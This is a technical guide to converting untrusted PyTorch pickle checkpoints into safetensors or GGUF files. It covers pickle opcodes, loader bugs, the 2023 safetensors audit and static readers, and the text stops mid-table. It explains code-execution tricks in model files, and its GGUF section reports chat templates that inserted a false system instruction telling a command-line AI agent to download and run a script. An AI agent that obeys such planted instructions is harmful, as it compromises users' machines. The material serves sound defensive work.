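# Converting untrusted model checkpoints to non-executable formats in-house

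## How a checkpoint is stored and why opening one can run code

A checkpoint is the file, or set of files, in which someone has saved a trained model. Many checkpoints on public sites are pickles. Pickle is the built-in way of saving objects in Python, the main programming language for such models, and it stores an object as a small program that rebuilds it. Opening a pickle runs that program, which can call functions that have nothing to do with the model. Some organizations therefore convert each checkpoint once, in a controlled place, by copying the model's numbers into a file that holds only data, and give their staff only that file. The usual format for it is safetensors, from Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest public site for sharing models.

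Extracting the numbers is the risky step because the original file is still a program. A converter that opens it in the ordinary way takes the same risk that conversion removes for later users. Whether the converter can avoid this risk depends on what the file contains.

### Tensors and state dicts

A neural network computes its output by combining its input with a large set of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. Software stores the weights in tensors, which are multi-dimensional arrays of numbers. Each tensor has a name, a shape (such as two rows by four columns) and a number type (such as 32-bit floating point).

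PyTorch, the most common library for building models, collects a model's tensors in a state dict, a dictionary from tensor names to tensors. *Serialization semantics* (2026), PyTorch's notes on saving and loading, gives the example of a model with two layers. The first layer turns four numbers into two, and the second turns those two into one. The state dict has four entries: `l0.weight`, with two rows and four columns; `l0.bias`, with two numbers; `l1.weight`, with one row and two columns; and `l1.bias`, with one number. Some layers also add buffers, which are numbers the model keeps but doesn't learn as weights, such as a running average of the values that have passed through.

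The state dict doesn't include the model's code. The example model replaces negative values with zero between its two layers, but that step isn't recorded in the thirteen numbers or their names. To use the state dict, a user first builds the model from Python source code and then loads the tensors into it. For compatibility, the PyTorch developers recommend saving only the state dict, which also makes conversion easier. But `torch.save`, PyTorch's saving function, accepts any object that pickle can handle, including a whole model object.

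### The PyTorch archive

Since version 1.6, `torch.save` has by default written an uncompressed ZIP archive with these parts:

- `data.pkl`, a pickle that describes the saved object, including the name, shape and number type of every tensor
- `data/`, a folder of files with the names `0`, `1`, `2` and so on, each of which holds the raw bytes of one storage
- `byteorder`, which gives the order of the bytes within each number ("little" or "big"), in files from version 2.1 onward
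- `version`, a version number for the loader

A storage is a one-dimensional array of numbers. A PyTorch tensor specifies how to read a storage, including where to start, what shape to give the result, and how far to step from one number to the next. Storages make up nearly all of a large checkpoint's size and contain only data. The pickle is small by comparison, but loading the checkpoint executes the pickle's instructions.

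Two tensors can share the same storage. In another of PyTorch's examples, one tensor holds the numbers 1 to 9 and a second holds only the even ones. The archive contains a single storage for both, so if a user loads the file and doubles the numbers in the second tensor, the first changes too. Tensors that share stored numbers are called tied tensors, and a converter needs a rule for handling them. A file can also contain numbers that no saved tensor uses. For example, saving a five-number slice of a 999-number tensor writes all 999 numbers to disk.

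Not every PyTorch file has this layout. Older files may be bare pickle streams with no ZIP archive. Tensors from certain accelerators, such as XLA devices, are stored in the pickle as NumPy arrays, so `data/` may be missing. File extensions don't reliably identify the format. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) identifies files by their opening bytes. A ZIP archive starts with the letters PK, a bare pickle with the hexadecimal byte 80, and a safetensors file with an eight-byte length followed by JSON. An in-house pipeline can sort incoming files the same way. It should also treat Dill and Joblib files as pickles, since both tools extend pickle's format and inherit its risk (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024, *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*).

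### The pickle machine

Python opens a pickle with a small interpreter called the pickle machine, which keeps objects in a stack and a memo. Instructions push objects onto the top of the stack and pop them off again. The memo is a numbered store for objects that the pickle uses more than once. The machine carries out each instruction once, from first to last, with no loops, conditions or arithmetic. When it reaches the `STOP` instruction, it returns the object on top of the stack.

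The machine does no harm when it loads plain data. *Never a dill moment*, a 2021 article by the security firm Trail of Bits, includes a trace of a pickle for a short list containing the number 1, the text "2" and a dictionary with one entry. The machine pushes an empty list, pushes the contents, fills in the dictionary and appends everything to the list, without importing or calling anything.

The pickle machine has dedicated instructions for Python's basic types, such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, but none for PyTorch tensors. To rebuild a tensor, it has to fetch a function from PyTorch and call it. The file gives the function's name, but it can name any Python function or class, and the machine will fetch it and call it.

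Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, sort the instructions that matter for security by what they do:

- Import instructions fetch a callable and push it onto the stack. `GLOBAL` and `STACK_GLOBAL` find it by module and name. `EXT1`, `EXT2` and `EXT4` find it by number, in a registry that Python keeps.
- Invoke instructions run something. `REDUCE` pops a callable and its arguments, makes the call and pushes the result. `NEWOBJ` creates an instance of a class. `BUILD` restores an object's saved attributes, and if the object's class has its own method for that purpose, `BUILD` calls the method.
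- Alter instructions, such as `SETITEM` and `APPEND`, change a dictionary or list that already exists.

The alter group can be dangerous because its instructions can change objects outside the model. Qin and colleagues found that a pickle can edit the registry that the `EXT` instructions use and then fetch a callable by number, so that no import instruction contains the callable's name. A defender who lists only the `GLOBAL` names in a file may therefore miss that callable.

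### Rebuilding one tensor

A checkpoint containing only `l0.weight` from the example above has eight 32-bit numbers, in two rows and four columns, which fill 32 bytes in `data/0`. The table shows how the machine runs this checkpoint's pickle, leaving out the instructions that only copy objects into the memo.

| Instructions | What the machine does | Stack afterwards, top at the right |
|---|---|---|
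| `PROTO` | Reads the version of the pickle format | (empty) |
| `EMPTY_DICT` | Pushes an empty dictionary | dictionary |
| `BINUNICODE` | Pushes the text "l0.weight" | dictionary, name |
| `GLOBAL` | Imports `_rebuild_tensor_v2` from the module `torch._utils` | dictionary, name, function |
| `MARK`, `MARK`, five items, `TUPLE` | Sets a marker for the function's arguments, then groups five items that describe the storage | dictionary, name, function, marker, description |
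| `BINPERSID` | Passes the description to PyTorch's loader, which returns the numbers in `data/0` | dictionary, name, function, marker, storage |
| Several pushes | Adds the offset 0, the shape (2, 4), the stride (4, 1) and the value False | as before, plus four arguments |
| `GLOBAL`, `EMPTY_TUPLE`, `REDUCE` | Imports Python's `OrderedDict` class and calls it with no arguments | as before, plus an empty ordered dictionary |
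| `TUPLE` | Groups everything above the marker into one set of arguments | dictionary, name, function, arguments |
| `REDUCE` | Calls the function with those arguments | dictionary, name, tensor |
| `SETITEM` | Files the tensor under its name | dictionary with one entry |
| `STOP` | Returns the dictionary | (empty) |

`BINPERSID` links the pickle to the raw bytes. A pickle stream can refer to an outside object by a persistent ID, and the loading program determines what that ID means. In PyTorch, the ID is the five-item description in the table: the word "storage", the number type, the file name "0", the device that held the tensor ("cpu") and the count of numbers (eight).

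The offset and stride determine how to read the storage. An offset of 0 means the tensor begins at the first number. A stride of (4, 1) means moving down one row skips four places and moving right one column skips one. If rows and columns are counted from zero, the number in row *i* and column *j* is at position 0 + 4*i* + *j*, so the entry in row 1, column 2 is at position 6. A tensor is fully determined by its file name, number type, offset, shape and stride, so a program that could read those five facts from the pickle would not need to call `_rebuild_tensor_v2`.

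Real checkpoints repeat the pattern many times. *03 LOADING TORCH MODEL DETAILS* traces a large language model's checkpoint and is the source for the order of steps in the table. The checkpoint has 291 tensors, the first of which has 525,336,576 numbers, about a gigabyte at two bytes each. Each tensor takes two `REDUCE` calls, so opening the file normally makes close to 600 calls, all legitimate. A defender cannot simply reject pickles that call functions, because that would reject every PyTorch checkpoint.

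### Why the same instructions can call any function

Nothing in this sequence is particular to tensors. The documentation of Python's *pickle* module includes a harmless demonstration. `GLOBAL` fetches `os.system`, a function that passes a line of text to the operating system as a command. The next instructions push the text "echo hello world" and wrap it as an argument, and `REDUCE` makes the call. The computer prints the greeting. These are the steps that rebuilt `l0.weight`, with a different name and a different argument, and the ordinary pickle machine has no list of permitted callables against which to check either one. (A restricted load adds such a list, and PyTorch has used one by default since version 2.6.)

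A pickle stores functions and classes by name, without their code, so they must already exist on the computer that opens the file. An attacker can still run their own code, because Python has built-in functions that run text as a program, and the pickle can supply the text. `GLOBAL` can also have effects without `REDUCE`, since importing a module runs its top-level code, as Trail of Bits point out, but this works only with modules that the computer can already find.

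A person who opens a malicious checkpoint may notice nothing. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* gives a demonstration that inserts a print instruction at the start of an ordinary pickle. Loading the pickle prints a message and then returns the original object intact. A checkpoint altered this way would still produce a working model, so a successful load is no evidence that the file was clean.

Python's developers do not regard any of this as a bug. In version 2.3, released in 2003, they dropped any suggestion that loading untrusted pickles might be safe, and the module's documentation now says to unpickle only trusted data. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all malicious models on Hugging Face are pickles, and that researchers have found some that profile the victim's system, steal credentials or open a remote shell for the attacker.

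### How common pickle still is

The best measurements up to 2025 also come from Kellas and colleagues. Ten times over about two years, they recorded the formats in every Hugging Face repository (one model's page and files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. The last count, in March 2025, covered 16,661 repositories. About 44.9% contained a pickle, and 21% offered the model only as a pickle. The pickle-only repositories had more than 400 million downloads a month in total and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

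*PickleFuzzer* (2026) reports that repositories with at least one pickle had a total of 2.1 billion monthly downloads, up from 500 million two years earlier. About 1.7 billion of those downloads went to repositories that also offered a safetensors copy, and because downloads are counted per repository, the figures do not show which copy people opened. The remaining 400 million are a better guide to how often users had no alternative.

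A 2026 count by Qin and colleagues found pickles in a much smaller share of repositories, 929 of 10,023 (9.3%). The 10,023 repositories were all created between July 2025 and June 2026 and each had more than 1,000 monthly downloads. The difference from 44.9% doesn't show a decline, because the 2026 sample has only new repositories, while the 2025 one included years of older models that people still download. Kellas and colleagues also judged formats by file extension alone, whereas Qin and colleagues started from extensions and then used Hugging Face's scan results or their own tests. The extension method probably overcounts, but not by enough to explain the gap, since only 580 of 10,125 files with suspicious extensions turned out not to need pickle.

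The newer figure does suggest that people who publish models today mostly choose another format. *CryptoTensors* (2025) likewise remarks that many leading language models are now released in safetensors by default. Some widely used repositories still contain pickles, though. The 929 repositories, whose publishers include OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, held 9,544 pickle files, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month. Hugging Face's scanner labeled 21 of the files "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution". Organizations will encounter pickles regularly if they rely on older or more specialized models, but perhaps seldom if they use only recent language models.

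Publishers could convert their own checkpoints. Hugging Face has a tool that converts a PyTorch checkpoint to safetensors and proposes the new file to the repository's owner, but Casey and colleagues found in their study of safetensors adoption that most owners ignore these proposals. When an owner accepts, the pickle file often stays in the repository so that older software can still load the model.

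Individual developers do not seem to fill the gap either. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examined 16,977 models that a public security database had flagged for unsafe loading or other threats, such as hidden backdoors, and found 3,757 of them in use in open-source projects on GitHub. In the recurring code patterns around these models, it found no step that verified where a model came from or cleaned it before use. The method would miss checks made outside the code, such as in a company's own mirror of approved models, and many flagged models may be harmless. Still, the result is a fair argument for doing the work centrally rather than relying on each project to do it.

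### The pipeline in outline

An in-house pipeline first downloads the checkpoint from the public site and records its exact version. A converter then extracts the tensors in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the effects of any code that runs inside it. Where possible, the converter uses a static reader, which parses the pickle's instructions as data and copies out the tensor bytes, or else a restricted load. It uses a full load, which runs whatever the file names, only if neither works. The converter writes the tensors to a new file, normally in safetensors format, or in GGUF for software that runs language models locally. A separate check compares the new file with the original, tensor by tensor. If they match, the organization publishes the new file in an internal registry from which staff and production systems get their models. The original goes into restricted storage,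 where the security team can retrieve it for a repeat conversion or an investigation and nobody else can load it by mistake.

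## What makes a file format non-executable

A file format is non-executable if a correct loader never runs instructions from the file. The loader's developers decide in advance what it can do, and the file supplies only names, shapes, number types and the numbers themselves. Pickle is dangerous because a pickle file can specify functions for the loader to call.

Whether a file format is non-executable depends on its loader as well as the format itself. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined how five machine learning libraries save models. Two of the libraries, XGBoost and Keras, can describe a model in JSON, a text format for lists and labeled values. An XGBoost file only fills in a structure whose code is already part of the library. Keras's loader, however, imported Python modules and called functions named in the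 JSON. Digregorio and colleagues built a Keras file that ran an operating-system command when loaded, even with the loader's "safe mode" on.

A model file's contents always control some of what its loader does. In a safetensors file, the code `F32` selects 32-bit floating point from a fixed list of number types, and whichever type is selected, the loader only reads bytes as numbers. Other formats let the file select from a list of operations, which may include multiplying two tensors or writing to the disk. Such a format is non-executable only if no operation on its list can affect anything outside the model's own calculation, either when the model is loaded or when it is run.

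### Bugs, hidden contents and harmful models

A non-executable format can still have a faulty loader. The security company Intruder lists a vulnerability in llama.cpp, a program for running GGUF models. In builds before b8146, an arithmetic overflow made the program reserve too little memory for part of a file. It then wrote at least 528 bytes from the file past the end of the reserved space. An attacker can sometimes exploit this kind of write to run code. The developers had already fixed a similar bug in the same source file, but the fix missed some places.

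Safetensors readers can have the same kind of fault. *Integer Overflow in safetensors-cpp Enables Heap Buffer Overflow via Malicious Model Files* describes an independent reader, written in C++, that multiplies a tensor's dimensions without checking for overflow. A 128-byte file with enormous dimensions passes the reader's checks because the product wraps around to a small number. The reference library, written in Rust, rejects the file.

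Developers can fix parser bugs without changing the file format, whereas function calls are part of the pickle format itself. A short parser also has less code that could contain bugs. *Crate safetensors*, Hugging Face's documentation for the reference safetensors library, puts the library at about 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for HDF5, an older scientific data format that Keras has used.

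A file can also contain a program that its loader never runs and that does nothing until something else extracts and starts it. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) traces the idea to *EvilModel*, a 2021 paper whose method hid malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights. A loader cannot rule this out, because any pattern of bits is a valid tensor. If a converter copies the weights exactly, it also copies the hidden bytes.

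The format also doesn't affect whether the model behaves well. If someone has trained a model to give wrong answers when the input contains a certain phrase, that behavior is in the weights and survives conversion. Loaded values can also cause harm outside the model if other software uses them without checking them. TensorFlow's security policy gives the example of a program that builds a file path from a text value in a checkpoint. Whoever wrote the checkpoint can then redirect the program to another file.

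### The safetensors layout

A safetensors file has three parts: an eight-byte number giving the length of the header, the header itself in JSON, and the raw bytes of the tensors. Suppose a file holds one tensor, `weight`, with two rows and two columns of 32-bit floating-point numbers: 1 and 2 in the top row, 3 and 4 in the bottom row. Its header is:

`{"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

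This text is 62 bytes long. The format allows trailing spaces in the header, and two of them pad it to 64 bytes so that the tensor data starts at a multiple of eight. The whole file is 88 bytes long. The table counts these bytes from zero and shows them in hexadecimal where that is useful.

| Position | Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | `40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | Header length, 64 |
| 8–69 | the JSON text above | Name, number type, shape and location of the tensor |
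| 70–71 | `20 20` | Two spaces of padding |
| 72–75 | `00 00 80 3F` | 1.0 (top left) |
| 76–79 | `00 00 00 40` | 2.0 (top right) |
| 80–83 | `00 00 40 40` | 3.0 (bottom left) |
| 84–87 | `00 00 80 40` | 4.0 (bottom right) |

All numbers are little-endian, meaning the least significant byte comes first. The two data offsets are relative to the start of the tensor data, which is at position 72. The second offset is the position just after the tensor's last byte.

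To open the file, the loader reads the header length and stops if it exceeds 100 MB, so a malicious file can't make it parse an enormous header. It then parses the JSON and checks the arithmetic. The tensor has 2 × 2 numbers of four bytes each, so its offsets must be 16 apart. Any further tensor would have to begin where the previous one ended, and the last must end where the file does. The file size must therefore equal 8 + *N* + *E* bytes, where *N* is the header length and *E* is the last end offset, which here is 8 + 64 + 16 = 88. The loader never looks up a function by a name from the file.

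A safetensors file can hold only tensors and an optional entry called `__metadata__`, which maps text labels to text values. It has no place for code or Python objects, which a PyTorch checkpoint can contain. A nested dictionary of training settings would have to be converted to text or stored in another file.

The format also has no strides, so a tensor that uses every second number of a storage, like the even-number example in the previous section, needs a compact copy in row order. Tensors cannot overlap in the file, so two tied tensors cannot share bytes, and the converter has to write the numbers twice or drop one of the names. According to Hugging Face, the ban on overlaps also means that loading a file should never take more memory than the file's size.

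PyTorch's *Security Policy* describes safetensors as the safest format for weights and the most restricted. It says restricted loading of a pickle is secure as far as PyTorch's developers know, but has a much larger attack surface.

### The 2023 audit

Before making safetensors a default, Hugging Face commissioned a security review with EleutherAI and Stability AI. Two consultants from Trail of Bits carried it out from 20 to 24 March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain et al., 2023) reports ten findings, none of high severity. Three were medium, three low, three informational, and one, which concerned a script for converting PyTorch files rather than the loader, was undetermined. The consultants rated the library's memory safety "strong", but its arithmetic, data handling and documentation "weak".

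The most notable finding was that the loader at the time checked for gaps between tensors but not for extra data after the last one. Anyone could therefore append bytes to a file, which made it easy to build a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once. For example, an attacker could append a Keras model to a safetensors file, and two programs would then load different models from it. A company's security check might examine the harmless model while its production system loads the other. The auditors built polyglots with Keras, PDF, ZIP and TFRecords, a TensorFlow data format, and made their report both a PDF and a ZIP archive containing the examples.

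Hugging Face changed the loader to reject trailing data, and its documentation now slightly overstates the effect by saying that this rule prevents polyglots. Any bytes are valid tensor data, so an attacker could declare a ZIP archive to be the file's last tensor and satisfy every rule. A converter can catch this by comparing the tensor names and shapes with those the model's code expects. The auditors also recommended adding a signature at the start of the file to identify the format, as well as a version number, but the layout still has neither.

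Duplicate keys can also make the same file load as different models. If a JSON header contains two entries called `weight`, the reference library rejects it, but Python's built-in JSON parser keeps the last entry and a popular Go parser keeps the first. Hugging Face responded by updating the documentation to forbid duplicate keys, but acknowledges there that some parsers may not comply. An organization can avoid the problem by using the reference library to both check and load files.

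The auditors also noted that the loader doesn't check tensors for infinities or NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero). A single NaN can spread through a model's calculations and spoil its output. Hugging Face documented the loader's behavior and left it unchanged, which is reasonable for a format that should return exactly what someone stored. A pipeline needs its own check to detect these values.

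Trail of Bits reviewed the repairs on 26 April 2023 and counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. Hugging Face had dealt with some of these, like the last two, through documentation. The unresolved finding was the acceptance of tensors with a dimension of zero, which contain no numbers. Hugging Face first banned these tensors but reversed the change because PyTorch and other libraries produce them.

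EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the review found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, and adds that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. The review took two person-weeks, a fair amount of scrutiny for such a small library. But the result applies to the code as of March 2023, and the developers have changed the library many times since.

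### Specification and governance in 2026

Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) announced on 8 April that the safetensors trademark, code repository and governance had moved from Hugging Face to the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit parent of the PyTorch Foundation. Two Hugging Face employees still lead the daily work and have seats on the project's Technical Steering Committee. A public document describes how outsiders can become maintainers. The move did not change the format. The developers are working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch may save models in safetensors, which would reduce the need for conversion.

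The specification is still a short text in the library's documentation, and it leaves some details to the code. For example, it does not define exactly which variants of JSON are valid, but relies on the parser that the reference library uses. The text and the code can also diverge. The text requires the header to begin with an opening brace, but according to the release notes in GitHub's *Bump safetensors from 0.7.0 to 0.8.0* (2026), the reader now accepts spaces before it. A strict parser written from the text would reject a file that the reference library accepts. This difference is harmless, but it is the kind the auditors warned about.

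In 2023 EleutherAI expected safetensors 1.0 "in the near future", but the library's package page (Patry, Georges and De Kok, 2026) lists version 0.8.0 in June 2026 and a test version of 0.9.0 in September. The format has been stable in practice, but new releases add number types that older loaders may not support, and files have no version number to indicate this. An organization should therefore pin the library version its converter uses and make sure its production systems can read the same number types.

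### Other formats under the same test

An organization may want a target format that includes the model's computation, or may receive a model in a format other than pickle. The table shows how the definition applies to the main candidate formats.

| Format | What it holds | Can the file determine what runs? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| safetensors | Tensors and text labels | No | Non-executable |
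| GGUF | Tensors, settings and usually a chat template | Loading runs nothing from the file, but the template runs before each reply | Non-executable weights with a small text-producing program |
| ONNX | A graph of operations and its weights | Only by combining operators from a limited set | Non-executable if no extension libraries are in use |
| TorchScript | Model code, pickles and tensors | Yes | Executable |
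| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of operations and its weights | Yes, with operators powerful enough to do harm | Executable |
| Keras, full model | A JSON description, weights and sometimes Python bytecode | Yes, if safe mode is off or fails | Treat as executable |
| Keras, weights only | Tensors in HDF5 | No | Non-executable, with a large parser |

ONNX and SavedModel both store a graph, a plan of which operations to apply to which tensors, but they differ in what those operations can do. ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, has a limited set of predefined machine learning operators. Digregorio and colleagues judge that this makes arbitrary code execution unlikely, and the developers of scikit-learn, another machine learning library, call ONNX their most secure option for saving models. However, users can add operators through external libraries, and a cautious organization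 would refuse files that need them. SavedModel uses TensorFlow's operators, which are much more powerful. Under TensorFlow's policy, users should assume that loading an untrusted SavedModel amounts to running arbitrary code, so harm from such a model doesn't count as a vulnerability in TensorFlow.

ONNX suits an organization that wants to run a model without its Python code. It does not replace the extraction step, because exporting to ONNX normally requires a working model, which someone must first load from the checkpoint. ONNX is also less suitable for further training.

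TorchScript is PyTorch's older way of saving a model together with its code. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TCHST 301* shows a TorchScript archive with Python source files in a `code/` folder, next to pickles. The TorchScript engine has more than 2,000 built-in operators. In a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, summarized in Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, researchers from Alibaba Cloud showed that two of these operators could write and read files. A TorchScript file could use them to run code even if the user had asked PyTorch for a restricted load.

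The developers have patched this, and PyTorch's *TorchScript* documentation now tells users to switch to a newer export function. But old archives still circulate, and they can be ZIP files, like ordinary checkpoints. A converter should look for the `code/` folder and set such files aside before trying a restricted load.

Keras is the clearest case of a data format with an executable loader. Its current format is a ZIP archive built around a JSON description. It also allows Lambda layers, which can contain the model author's own Python code in compiled form. Safe mode, available since version 2.13 and on by default, should block that code, but Digregorio and colleagues found three ways around it:

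- The JSON could name an arbitrary Python function as a layer, as in the example at the start of this section. Keras 3.9 restricted imports to a short list of trusted modules.
- A Lambda layer could call one of Keras's own functions and switch safe mode off during loading. Keras added further checks and blocked the functions involved.
- For files in the older HDF5 format, Keras ignored the safe mode setting without any warning. Version 3.11.3 extended the protection to them.

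When Digregorio and colleagues reported the HDF5 problem, Google's security team declined to fix it and told them not to rely on safe mode as a security boundary. The Keras developers then fixed it. The flaws are now closed, but given how many there were, a loader that turns names from a file into Python objects seems hard to secure. The weights-only format avoids the issue because the user supplies the model's structure separately.

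### Hidden programs in GGUF files

GGUF is the most likely target besides safetensors, because llama.cpp and similar programs require it. A GGUF file contains a header, a table of settings, a table of tensors, padding and the weights, in that order. The loader reads only the ranges listed in the tensor table. Unlike the safetensors loader, it ignores any bytes after the last tensor.

One of the settings is usually a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model receives. C++ runtimes execute it in a restricted engine without access to Python, so it can produce text but cannot reach the operating system. Under the definition, the template is still an instruction from the file that the runtime carries out.

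Attackers have used both features. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. Two actors were responsible. Mir2k, the actor behind the larger campaign, had uploaded two models that each contained a Windows remote-access program after the last tensor. One copy of the program was followed by half a megabyte of filler, so a scanner that read only the end of the file would miss it. The other copy was compressed, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for.

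The hidden program could not start by itself. On the day of the scan, Mir2k changed both models' templates to include an instruction to begin every answer with a command. If a user copied and ran the command, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. The other actor, timdedid, used templates that inserted a false system instruction when a trigger phrase appeared. The instruction was for an AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

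The loader did not run the attacker's program in either case. The attacks relied on a person or an agent to run it, and the non-executable format gave no protection against that. The method seems rare, with five models found among more than three million, although Düzgün also reproduced two further hiding places in the lab, and other scans might find different cases. Because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, the number of victims may be well below 2,428.

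Trailing data in a GGUF file is easy to detect without running anything. The file should end where its last tensor ends, which is the start of the data section plus that tensor's end offset, and anything beyond that point is suspicious. An open-source tool, gguf-radar, makes this check and can write a clean file with the same weights. A pipeline that builds its own GGUF files from extracted tensors also drops any trailing bytes, but it has to take the chat template from a reviewed source. Organizations that download ready-made GGUF files should rebuild them the same way, even though no pickle is involved.

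## Reading tensors from a pickle without running arbitrary code

A converter can extract the weights from an ordinary PyTorch checkpoint without unpickling it. It can read each tensor's description in the pickle as text and copy the numbers from the storage files.

The two methods that avoid running arbitrary code are a static reader and a restricted load. The static reader is safer in principle because it calls nothing that the file names. The restricted load still calls functions and classes from an approved list, but it comes with PyTorch.

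### How a static reader works

One static reader is pt-loader, an open-source converter written in Rust. Its tests include a small checkpoint with a single tensor, `layer.weight`, which has the numbers 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 and 4 in its bottom row. pt-loader converts it as follows:

1. It checks that the file is below a size limit and starts with the four bytes of a ZIP archive. It refuses older checkpoints that are bare pickle streams.
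2. It finds `data.pkl` and parses the instructions into a tree of values. Where Python would import `_rebuild_tensor_v2` and call it, pt-loader only records the name and the arguments.
3. It searches the tree for tensor descriptions. Here it finds one, with storage file `0`, four 32-bit floating-point numbers, offset 0, shape (2, 2) and stride (2, 1).
4. It reads `data/0` and checks the length. Four numbers of four bytes each need 16 bytes, which is what the file contains.
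5. It works out which bytes belong to the tensor. The start is 0 × 4 = 0 and the length is 2 × 2 × 4 = 16, so the tensor takes up bytes 0 to 15. pt-loader stops if this arithmetic overflows or the range runs past the end of the storage.
6. It copies those bytes into a safetensors file under the name `layer.weight`.

The new file has the same 16 bytes of tensor data as the safetensors example in the previous section. Another of pt-loader's tests replaces the tensor with a call to `os.system`. The converter stops with an error when it parses the pickle, before writing any output.

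Real checkpoints seem simple enough for this kind of parsing. Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, that works through a pickle's instructions and puts a placeholder wherever the file calls something outside PyTorch's approved list. This step succeeded on all 1,051 files in their test set, the largest being 31.7 GB, and took an average of 0.17 seconds per file. DITTO doesn't extract tensors, but it has to follow the same instructions as a program that does.

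A static reader may also be able to read files that a restricted load rejects, because it can treat an unfamiliar class as a label. The pt-loader documentation uses a checkpoint from YOLO, a family of object-detection models, as its example. YOLO checkpoints often contain a whole model object, and PyTorch's restricted load rejected all 63 that Kellas and colleagues tested. pt-loader writes the names and settings of such objects to a text file, `model.yaml`, and puts the tensors in the safetensors file.

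### Tensors with gaps between their numbers

The straight copy in step 6 is correct only if the tensor is contiguous, meaning that its numbers sit next to each other in the storage, in row order. The tensor of even numbers from the first section is not contiguous. Its storage holds the whole numbers 1 to 9, and PyTorch uses eight bytes for each, so the storage is 72 bytes long. The tensor has offset 1, shape (4) and stride (2).

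For a tensor like this, the reader has to locate each number separately. The entry with indices *i*, *j* and so on is at position

offset + *i* × (first stride) + *j* × (second stride) + …

which gives the following for the even numbers:

| Entry | Position in storage | First byte | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 0 × 2 = 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 + 1 × 2 = 3 | 24 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 | 40 | 6 |
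| 3 | 1 + 3 × 2 = 7 | 56 | 8 |

The reader should first check that the highest position, 7, is inside the storage, whose positions run from 0 to 8. It then writes these four numbers one after another, since safetensors does not store strides.

pt-loader does not gather numbers in this way. It has an option, `strict_contiguous`, that rejects any tensor whose stride differs from the contiguous one. If the option is off, version 0.1.1 ignores the stride and copies an unbroken run of bytes. For the even numbers it would copy 32 bytes starting at byte 8, which contain 2, 3, 4 and 5. The output has the right name, shape and number type, so the mistake is easy to miss.

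A transposed matrix is even harder to catch. If a storage holds 1, 2, 3 and 4, a tensor with shape (2, 2) and stride (1, 2) has rows 1, 3 and 2, 4, but copying the storage in order produces rows 1, 2 and 3, 4. The copy contains the same numbers in a different order, so even comparing sums would not reveal the error. Anyone who uses pt-loader should keep the strict option on and send the files it rejects to a restricted load.

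A stride can also be zero, which repeats one stored number along a whole dimension. A tiny file can therefore describe an enormous tensor, so a reader that supports strides needs a limit on its output size.

### Where static readers can go wrong

Pickle has no official specification, so the developer of a static reader has to work from Python's own code. Python contains three pickle parsers. Two load objects, one written in Python and one in C, and the third, `pickletools`, lists a file's instructions without running them. *PickleFuzzer* describes a program that feeds random pickles to all three and compares the results. The program found 14 differences, each within ten minutes of starting a run.

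Four of the differences affect security, because `pickletools` rejected a file that at least one loader accepted. For example, `pickletools` read certain numbers only in decimal, while the loaders also accepted hexadecimal. As a result, PickleScan, a scanner that relies on `pickletools`, raised no alert about a test file that ran a command when loaded. By the time *PickleFuzzer* appeared, Python's developers had fixed three of the four.

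This kind of disagreement does more damage in a scanner than in a static reader, because someone may trust the scanner's result and load the original file. If a static reader misreads the file, the conversion fails or produces wrong numbers, which a later comparison can catch, and the original still hasn't run. This advantage disappears if the pipeline does a full load whenever a conversion fails.

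A reader can also deliberately change a tensor's number format. Version 0.1.1 of pt-loader converts 16-bit floating-point numbers to 32-bit ones. Every 16-bit value has an exact 32-bit equivalent, so the values stay the same, but the tensor takes up twice the space and no longer matches the original bit for bit. pt-loader records a hash (a short fingerprint) of each tensor in `model.yaml`, but it computes the hash after the conversion, so the hash can't confirm that a 16-bit tensor matches the original.

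If the archive's `byteorder` entry is "big", the converter also has to reverse the bytes of each number before writing it to safetensors.

pt-loader's developers warn that any 0.1 release may change its behavior without notice. An organization that adopts it should pin one version and test it on the kinds of checkpoint it expects to receive.

### PyTorch's restricted load

PyTorch's restricted load, `weights_only=True`, replaces Python's pickle machine with a smaller one that rejects most imports and calls. In an older release, this machine (*_weights_only_unpickler.py*) supports 34 instructions and stops with an error at any other, including the `EXT` instructions, which can fetch a callable without naming it. The table shows how the machine treats the instructions that matter most for security.

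| Instruction | What the restricted loader allows |
|---|---|
| `GLOBAL` | Only names in a dictionary of approved objects that are already in memory; it never imports a module |
| `REDUCE` | Only calls to objects in that dictionary |
| `NEWOBJ` | Only new PyTorch parameters, or objects of classes that the user has approved |
| `BUILD` | Only changes to tensors, parameters, ordered dictionaries and objects of user-approved classes |
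| `APPEND`, `APPENDS` | Only additions to lists |
| `SETITEM`, `SETITEMS` | Any object on top of the stack, with no check on its type |

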